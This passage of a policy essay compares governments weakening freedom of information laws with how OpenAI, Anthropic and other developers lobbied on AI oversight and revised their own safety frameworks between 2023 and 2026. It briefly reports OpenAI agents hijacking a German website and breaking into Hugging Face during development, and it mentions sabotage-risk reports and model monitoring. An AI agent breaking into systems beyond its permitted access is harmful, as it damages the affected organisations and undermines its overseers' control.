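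| Case | Who had backed openness | Who moved to weaken it | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1998–2000 | Blair's Labour | The same party and leader | Reversal, law diluted |
| Britain, 2015–16 | Cameron | The same leader | Attempted reversal, failed |
| Britain, 2026 | Starmer's Labour | The same party | Possible reversal, unfinished |
| British Columbia, 2020–21 | New Democrats | The same party and leader | Reversal, fee added |
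| Australia, 2025 | Labor | The same party | Attempted reversal, opposed in the Senate |
| Hungary, 2013 | Fidesz | The same party | Reversal, law weakened |
| Ireland, 2003 | Fine Gael and Labour | Fianna Fáil-led government | Change of actor, fees added |
| Ireland, 2014 | Fine Gael and Labour | Nobody | Promise kept, law restored |
| India, 2019 and 2023 | Congress-led government | Bharatiya Janata Party | Change of actor, law weakened |
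| Mexico, 2024–25 | Earlier governments | Morena | Change of actor, institute abolished |

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often champions reverse their position. But the two most damaging changes, in Ireland and Mexico, were made by politicians who had not championed the laws, while champions mostly diluted their laws or failed to change them. This fits Straw's account of why Labour's bill survived. A new government faces less political damage for weakening a law it never promised, because critics can't quote its past speeches supporting the law.

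### Why governments pass these laws at all

Daniel Berliner's *The Political Origins of Transparency* (2014) tested whether political competition explains the adoption of FOI laws. It used event history models, which follow each country year by year until it passes a law and estimate what makes passage more likely in a given year. Countries were more likely to pass a law when the opposition posed a credible threat to the government and when power had changed hands often in recent years. Berliner argued that politicians who might lose office want to secure their own access to information afterwards.

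Berliner and Erlich's *Competing for Transparency* (2015) tested the same idea within one country, comparing Mexico's 31 states and its federal district, which share a national constitution and many other things that differ between countries. More politically competitive states passed their laws sooner, even after accounting for the governing party, corruption and the strength of civil society. Elections, inaugurations and new laws fell on different dates in different states, which helped to distinguish possible motives. The timing best fitted the explanation that politicians passed the laws as insurance against losing power.

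Later federal events also fit the theory. Morena abolished the national institute when the party was dominant and had little reason to expect to need it soon. But a single case can't confirm the theory, and López Obrador's long-standing dislike of the institute may also help explain its abolition.

Britain fits the theory poorly. Labour had just won a majority of 179 seats after 18 years out of power, so by Berliner's measures it had little need of insurance against losing power. It passed a freedom of information law anyway, and its public promises explain this better than its electoral position does. McClean compared five democracies and found that advocates of openness used almost identical arguments in all of them, so their beliefs can't explain why some countries legislated decades before others. He looked instead at who held those beliefs and whether the political system let them act.

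Both of Berliner's studies explain why governments adopt freedom of information laws, but neither tests whether governments weaken those laws once they become secure, which is the part of the theory that matters most for incumbents. The British figures on refusals are the closest evidence on this question, and they show a slow decline under both insecure and secure governments.

### What carries over to AI

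Freedom of information laws bind the governments that pass them, so the closest parallel in AI is a company's own safety framework or a government's rules on its own use of AI. A company lobbying on a licensing bill, by contrast, can oppose the rule but can't rewrite it.

FOI laws have also had many defenders, which AI companies' safety promises lack. Worthy (2025), in *Freedom of Information*, cites a poll suggesting that one in ten people in Britain had made a request by 2023, and newspapers of both left and right depend on the law for stories. These users objected each time a government proposed cuts, and tens of thousands wrote to the 2015 commission. Few people would notice if a developer changed the threshold at which it tests a model for dangerous capabilities. AI companies should therefore find it easier to weaken their promises openly than British governments found it to amend the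 Act, so the survival of FOI laws offers little reassurance about safety frameworks.

The slower forms of weakening probably carry over better to AI oversight. A government that kept a pre-release review but cut its testing staff, shortened the time allowed or covered fewer models would be doing what governments have done to FOI. People watching only for repeal would miss these changes. Outsiders noticed the decline in Britain because the Cabinet Office publishes the number of requests, refusals and late answers every quarter. An AI testing programme would be much easier to hold to its original purpose if it published how many models it examined, how long it had with each and how often developers acted on its findings.

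Oversight also threatens ministers and developers in different ways. An FOI request can embarrass a minister or occasionally end a career, while a pause in training could make a developer lose its position in the market. If ministers weakened a law mainly to avoid embarrassment, developers have a stronger motive to weaken the laws that govern them. But a safety test can protect a developer from its own mistakes, while releasing a document seldom protects a minister.

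## What AI companies asked lawmakers for, 2023 to 2026

Unlike ministers who disliked freedom of information and could amend their own law, AI companies have to persuade lawmakers, and their letters, testimony and draft bills show what they asked for. OpenAI asked for weaker oversight between 2023 and 2025, then moved partway back in 2026. Anthropic publicly asked for stronger oversight as it overtook OpenAI in revenue, but the one federal bill it is known to have drafted was weaker than the proposals in its chief executive's essays.

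### From a licence to a letter of opposition

In May 2023, Altman proposed a licensing agency, specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, and independent audits. PBS (2023) reported that the agency could be American or global. Nobody had yet written a bill for him to endorse. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, saw no immediate sign that Congress would pass sweeping AI rules.

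The following year, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks before deployment and keep the ability to shut a model down, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*. The bill did not require developers to get a licence, so in that respect it demanded less than Altman had offered.

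OpenAI opposed the bill on August 21, 2024, in a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because only federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear threats. Kwon also warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to giving the state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models responsibility for national security risks. But that objection was about who would enforce the bill's duties, and Kwon named no duty that would be wrong if Congress imposed it.

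The three federal bills OpenAI endorsed in the letter suggest that it did not want the same duties from Congress. One would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have expanded access to research computing, and the third would have funded AI education. None would have required developers to pass a test before releasing a model.

OpenAI had said it preferred national rules to state ones, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. If OpenAI had opposed the bill mainly because it would have been a state law, it should have been asking Congress for a federal equivalent by the following spring. Instead, in March 2025 it proposed a voluntary federal scheme that would also have shielded participating companies from state AI laws, and in May Altman called prior approval "disastrous". Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against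 regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that he told senators America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". She found almost no mention of AI safety in his testimony, compared with dozens of mentions in 2023.

OpenAI's staff had also changed. Goldman reports that half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) covers a letter in which two former researchers criticised the company's stance on SB 1047. Tushnet's point about senators applies here in a weaker form. Altman was still in charge, so the company's change of position counts as a reversal, but many of the people who would have argued against it internally had left.

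### The letter on SB 53

In August 2025 the California legislature was considering SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. The bill required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it included no power to stop a model's release.

In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI asked California to count a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it was already working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Under its proposal, it would therefore have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

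The European half of this request had some substance, because the code contains duties much like those California was considering, but the federal half had much less. Either one would have been enough, so a company could have satisfied a state law by signing a voluntary agreement. Lehane also asked California to exempt small developers, and argued that Chinese companies would ignore state rules and benefit from the burden on American competitors.

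Newsom signed SB 53 that September. OpenAI had lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A year later Lehane put SB 53 first in a list of state laws that OpenAI "has supported", without saying when the support began. In the same post he admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it was now backing, but he didn't say this about SB 53. A company gives up little by supporting a law already in force, since it has to comply anyway. The list is misleading about OpenAI's position in 2025.

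### What came back in 2026

OpenAI's position began to harden in June 2026. As evidence grew that AI was speeding up AI development, the company proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that the proposal came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on three state laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law went furthest because it required annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning states would agree on common rules and Congress would then adopt them.

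In the same weeks, Altman was urging Congress to fund testing but keep it voluntary. The Next Web reported that he wanted the Commerce Department to hire more scientists. The executive order had asked companies to hand over models for up to 30 days before full release.

On July 15, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. He told states to stick to those essentials, warning that anything more risked "policy creep", and said they shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

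Five weeks later OpenAI asked California for that kind of addition. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their security throughout development. On September 9 it asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four California bills. Two set up a system for independent AI assessors and auditors, one protected children who use companion chatbots, and one required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

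The table compares these requests with Altman's in 2023.

| | May 2023 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A new agency licenses any effort above a capability threshold | None; Altman lobbied against required approval |
| Tests | Specific tests that a model must pass before release | Mandatory federal testing, with CAISI in the lead |
| Audits | Independent audits | Independent audits or assessments, required by law |
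| Power to stop a model | The agency can withdraw the licence | Governments agree "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping; Lehane names no official who could block a release |
| Incident reports | Not among Altman's three requests | Required, including notice to organisations that a model has hacked |

OpenAI again asked for audits and tests, along with stricter reporting rules than any Altman proposed in 2023, but it did not return to licensing. By September Lehane was saying that development might have to slow or stop, a large concession from a company that had warned against being slowed down. But he describes OpenAI's own safety framework as what currently obliges it to stop, and he leaves open who would require this under a law.

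OpenAI was also already doing some of what it now wants the law to require. Altman (2023) described in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* how the non-profit Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for dangerous autonomous abilities before its release. A company that has used outside testers for years gives up much less under an audit law than under a licensing requirement.

The September endorsements are also weaker evidence because of their timing. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Reuters reported that Newsom signed two of them on the same day. At that point an endorsement could only help prevent a veto.

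The August request is more convincing because it would have bound OpenAI in a situation it had handled badly. Lehane writes that when a company's models break into an organisation's protected systems during development, the company should have to notify that organisation promptly. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. The rule OpenAI asked for would probably have made it tell the site's owner.

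### Whether the 2026 proposals protect OpenAI

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August request could create a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. If the law required the same safeguards of every developer, smaller ones would have to hire safety staff and buy monitoring systems that OpenAI already has. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

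OpenAI replies that the rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Lehane wants a federal framework that doesn't entrench incumbents and frontier rules that don't restrict openly released models. He says most of those models compete on cost and control, not raw capability. He also argues that public standards would reduce the leading laboratories' power, because they currently write their own safety rules.

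The reply works for start-ups, which OpenAI's August request would have burdened only if California later lowered SB 53's revenue threshold, but it works less well for companies just above the threshold. The point about laboratories writing their own rules is true, but it addresses a different complaint, because a law can take power over safety away from OpenAI and still burden its competitors.

I think OpenAI's 2026 lobbying against the licence is the best evidence against the moat theory, because a licence would deter new entrants more than a monitoring rule would.

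### Anthropic's account of SB 1047 and SB 53

In December 2026 Amodei answered a critic who had accused Anthropic of lobbying for less than it publicly advocated. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) includes his full reply in Chinese translation. The reply is his own account, and some of it is hard to check, but it describes a developer's lobbying in more detail than companies usually offer.

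Amodei concluded in 2024 that Newsom would veto SB 1047 unless at least one large developer was neutral or supportive, and that all of them hated it. Anthropic had about 500 employees then and didn't count as large. He spent weeks on the bill, drafted several alternative versions, and wrote most of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments. After objections from the industry, the legislature weakened the bill by dropping the Frontier Model Division, a planned state body that would have overseen AI safety. Amodei then tried to talk other companies out of their opposition and believes he nearly succeeded. Anthropic sent a cautiously supportive letter, and he called the governor to say the same. He also says that one investor made a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

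Newsom's veto supports Amodei's reading of the politics but gives little support to his strategy, because the compromise weakened the bill and it still failed. Amodei argues that safety advocates did lasting damage by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan cause, which helped build the coalition against regulation in 2025 and 2026. One state bill seems unlikely to have had that much effect. The same period brought a new president and a scare about Chinese competition, and investors who disliked regulation had plenty of money with or without the bill.

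Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic settled for a weak bill in SB 53, which the company endorsed before it passed. He says Anthropic had written a stronger draft that fed into the bill, and that the bill's author then weakened the bill so that one more large developer, which he doesn't name, would be at least neutral. If he is right, companies that opposed the bill still shaped it. He also says SB 53's passage made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

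In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He thought the risks had become clearer with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

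In his December reply, Amodei describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to support real government power to block releases. That is true only if Altman's 2023 testimony, which he never turned into a legislative proposal, doesn't count.

Amodei went further in the autumn. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies with the same access as employees, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace.

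Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Karpf worries that the industry would end up policing itself. That is a fair objection to voluntary pledges, but it has less force against Amodei's plan for legislation, which would put governments in charge of much of the pacing. Amodei thinks leading the market gives Anthropic more influence over how careful its rivals are, but he admits that it also speeds up the whole field.

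### The leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, between Amodei's two essays on pacing, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and would involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

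Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Both bills, at least as then written, would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was, because it also prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending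 one on catastrophic-risk grounds. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's.

The draft also falls short of what Amodei had asked for in June. Under the draft, a model could stay on the market until the government won a case against it, whereas an aircraft can't carry passengers until the regulator certifies it. Amodei had wanted private evaluators that the government authorised and inspected, which the draft doesn't require.

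Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and he promised to rewrite the part of the bill on state laws. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law, and compared the bill's court process to the way courts already handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later.

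In December Amodei admitted that the text overrode too much state law and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented it as a complete bill. He said he hadn't read it because it was a quick translation of the June framework for congressional offices that had asked for one, and Anthropic wasn't seriously trying to pass it. He now wanted federal rules mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed. But he also insisted that Anthropic had always lobbied for exactly what it published, which is hard to reconcile with the clauses on evaluators. A congressional office that receives draft text from a company will reasonably assume the company would accept it, whether or not the chief executive has read it.

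Amodei defended the use of courts by saying that, in his experience, agencies with unlimited power to block a product often have no disciplined process and end up lenient, while agencies that must justify themselves to a judge are more rigorous. He gives no examples, and his own June essay describes a case that doesn't fit his claim. It complains that American and European drug regulators, who can refuse approval without suing anyone, take seven or eight years over a new medicine and assume it probably won't work. An agency could also block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, which would provide the discipline Amodei wants while keeping the model off the market in the meantime.

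Hashim and Mowshowitz have a simpler explanation. They think that after the Trump administration treated Anthropic harshly, the company became more afraid of officials using a blocking power against it than of officials lacking one. In the insurance model this would be an increase in c, the burden of oversight on whoever is in the lead. A company can sincerely want a regulator without wanting this government to be the regulator, but a law written around that fear would outlast the administration that caused it.

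### Other developers and campaign money

Microsoft followed almost the same path as OpenAI. Nine days after Altman's 2023 testimony, its president, Brad Smith, also proposed a new agency and licences for the most capable models. Tech Brew reported that Smith and the other executives at the 2025 hearing wanted protection from a growing patchwork of state rules. Microsoft didn't have a leading model of its own in either year, so its shift is hard to attribute to technical leadership. But as a major investor in OpenAI, it could be expected to agree with OpenAI.

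In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, and in 2025 it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It never pushed for licensing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own ideas about governing AI, which Lehane praised.

Meta has opposed binding rules most consistently. It fought SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code in 2025, although its models usually trailed the best. This counts against any theory in which trailing companies want restraints on the leader. But Meta also releases many of its models openly, which gives it a separate reason to oppose rules that assume a developer can shut a model down.

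Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in August 2024, when xAI was about a year old and far behind the larger developers. Those larger developers opposed the bill, while Anthropic and xAI, then two of the smaller ones, gave it some kind of support. This is the closest match in the lobbying record to the pattern the power view predicts. But Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years before he founded xAI, and he was already feuding with OpenAI.

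People also show what they want from lawmakers through campaign spending, which costs more than testimony. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That November it announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported. Brockman spent his own money, so his contribution doesn't strictly contradict the company's position, but a New York legislator would have had trouble separating his position from OpenAI's.

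Meta set up its own political groups in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Amodei says the company was funding opposition to Leading the Future, and that it put a lot of resources into defeating several attempts to override state laws. Since Anthropic had to comply with those laws, this spending is the best evidence that it meant what it said about them.

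### What the dates rule out

The table sets OpenAI's requests against other events that might explain them.

| Date | OpenAI's request | Federal government | Company and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Licences, tests, audits | Biden, no bill close to passing | GPT-4 leads the field |
| August 2024 | Reject SB 1047, regulate federally | Biden | Still among the leaders |
| May 2025 | No prior approval | Trump, who has dropped Biden's AI order | More than 500 million weekly users |
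| August 2025 | Treat other agreements as compliance with state law | Trump | Revenue run rate of $13 billion |
| June 2026 | Fund tests, require audits, no approvals | Trump, who has just asked for voluntary testing | Anthropic close to OpenAI in revenue or ahead |
| August 2026 | Add duties to SB 53 | Trump | Month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | Trump | More rogue incidents, a jump in capabilities, plans to sell shares |

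OpenAI was already the technical leader in 2023, so technical leadership can't explain why it later turned against oversight. If growing power explains the change, the relevant growth must be in users and revenue.

The change of president explains only part of the shift in OpenAI's position. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 more than two months before Trump won the election, and Kwon's letter praised Biden's executive order. The new element in August 2024 was a binding bill close to reaching the governor. The cheap-talk argument predicts that companies will praise regulation in general and object when a specific law approaches. The election better explains OpenAI's next step, when it stopped arguing about which government should regulate and started arguing against approval requirements altogether.

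The security incidents are the explanation that best fits the hardening in 2026. A change of party can't be the cause, because the hardening happened under one president. On July 15 Lehane was warning states not to add to the common rules. OpenAI then disclosed the July break-ins, including one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August 21 OpenAI was asking California for rules on the stage of development where the break-ins had happened.

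Lehane credits a jump in capabilities instead, and the two explanations are hard to separate, since a model has to be very capable to break into another company. Anthropic is a rough comparison. It had seen similar gains in its own models and asked for mandatory testing and blocking powers in June, before either company had disclosed its models' break-ins. That same month, OpenAI was asking Congress not to require approvals. Knowing what the models could do was apparently enough for Anthropic, while OpenAI changed its position only after a public embarrassment. OpenAI had also lost its revenue lead by then, which would be a reason to want more oversight under the power view.

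That view fits Anthropic less well, because the company's public demands became stricter throughout the months in which it took over first place. In Anthropic's case, only the leaked draft supports the view. Amodei says the draft came from a staff exercise that he hadn't read, while his critics say it shows what the company asks for when it doesn't expect the public to see. The bills that Anthropic endorses in 2027 should help settle which account is right, because Amodei has now said publicly which five things they need to contain.

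## How AI companies changed the limits they set on themselves

An AI company can rewrite its own safety framework in a board meeting, without persuading legislators as it would have to do to weaken a law. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer can propose changes, and the board approves them. The company changed the policy eight times in less than three years. Some changes added safeguards or outside scrutiny, but the largest, in February 2026, removed the promise that had attracted the most attention.

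### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft for any model that could, for example, seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged when it launched the policy that it would have to pause if a model became that capable before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps the same wording.

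Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had planned to define them once it knew more about the risks. It had also hoped that governments would by then be helping with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

The policy also had an escape clause. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Ordinary competition could trigger this version, since it required only one such developer. Anthropic added that if it used the clause, it would invest significantly in persuading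 the US government to regulate.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 version also made the testing rules more flexible. Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It dropped a rule that tests had to leave a sixfold safety margin, because it couldn't measure the margin reliably. But it also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

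Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken some of its own rules in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were minor failures, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have looked for them if it didn't care about its policy. But in several cases it responded by loosening the rule it had broken.

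In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time, so the old rule would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 by then. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous capabilities don't develop in neat levels.

On May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The threats it covered had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and now they excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon would more likely trick a public model than steal one. That is plausible, but Anthropic would have had little need to change the standard a week before launch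 if it could already meet the earlier version.

None of these changes was dramatic, and Anthropic had a reason for each. They resemble the slow weakening of freedom of information in Britain more than the abolition of Mexico's information institute.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. The table compares version 3.0 with the one before it, mostly following GovAI's analysis.

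| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or release | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals | Strong safeguards by default, weaker ones if a rival proceeds without them | Modest safeguards by default, stronger ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic clearly leads |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A standard for Anthropic's own future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
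| AI that speeds up AI research | Written case that Anthropic has controlled the risk, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | No such case required; a higher threshold, based on the pace of AI progress |
| Publications | Reports on particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it gave up a set of promises about more dangerous future models.

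The second row matters most. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a rival was careless. Since February 2026 it has had to raise them only if there is strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so the evidence will usually be unclear, and under the 2024 clause that meant Anthropic had to keep its safeguards. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a company that fears its own systems should pause once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires much more than this, because there must be strong evidence about every competitor with such a model.

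In exchange, outsiders can see more. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it has to cover some models that only its staff use. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board must approve the report and Anthropic must describe its efforts to get better regulation.

The roadmap's goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards better than hundreds of outside hackers could, and it was only moderately confident it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, by its own assessment.

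### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold. But its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, though the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. These problems are a good reason to doubt that thresholds can persuade other companies to act. They are a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because Anthropic already had a workable way to handle uncertain cases, which was to apply the stricter safeguards.

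The nearest threshold had also become inconvenient for Anthropic, because the requirement attached to it was about to apply. On February 10, 2026, the company said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy no longer contained that threshold or its requirement. Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it still did some of the work the requirement involved.

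Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", which was a fair description of Washington in February. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules and six companies had signed the White House accord, yet Anthropic hadn't restored its promise. If the climate had been the main reason, Anthropic should have restored at least part of the promise as support for regulation grew.

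Anthropic's remaining reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But the standard Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation was SL4, one level lower. SL4 may also be extremely expensive for a company acting alone, but RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that.

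Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had championed if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, before he joined Anthropic. In his defence of version 3.0, he says the biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. He describes how much effort ASL-3 took and thinks sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. Anthropic also argues that the old policy rewarded self-deception, because crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, which gave staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed it.

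This argument about incentives is the best part of the defence because it explains why a sincere supporter of pausing might drop the promise to pause. But it applies to any rule with serious consequences. For example, a factory that must close when its emissions exceed a limit has a reason to misread its meters, and the usual remedy is to have someone else read them.

### Whether the promise had been binding

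Critics replied that Anthropic and its staff had presented the policy as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* that policies like Anthropic's were a better route to a pause than a general call for one, because they set the conditions in advance. Anyone who read that post or the opening lines of the policy would have expected Anthropic to stop, although the footnotes showed that it might not.

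GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The promise benefited Anthropic while it lasted. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He offers this as evidence that good behaviour spreads, but it also means that Anthropic's promises helped it recruit staff years before keeping those promises required any sacrifice.

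At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic also joined OpenAI, Google, xAI and others in committing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. According to the collective-action argument, competitors need to make this kind of promise together. But nothing enforced this one, and each company chose its own thresholds.

The GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't develop safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and be tempted to understate the danger, or drop the promise openly and publish more. They preferred the third. They still worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release dangerous models, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without copying the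 reports.

Some critics were less alarmed than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Their low expectations make the change look smaller, but they are a poor defence of the company, because anyone who already doubted the old promise has just as much reason to doubt the new ones.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, without restoring the pause. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, and it let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it required itself to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. The same update let it limit access to the full reports, as long as at least 200 employees could read them. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could.

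The July update also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. For example, if more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain.

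Since July, Anthropic has not considered the threshold crossed if AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace may not indicate. Still, the change made the threshold harder to cross.

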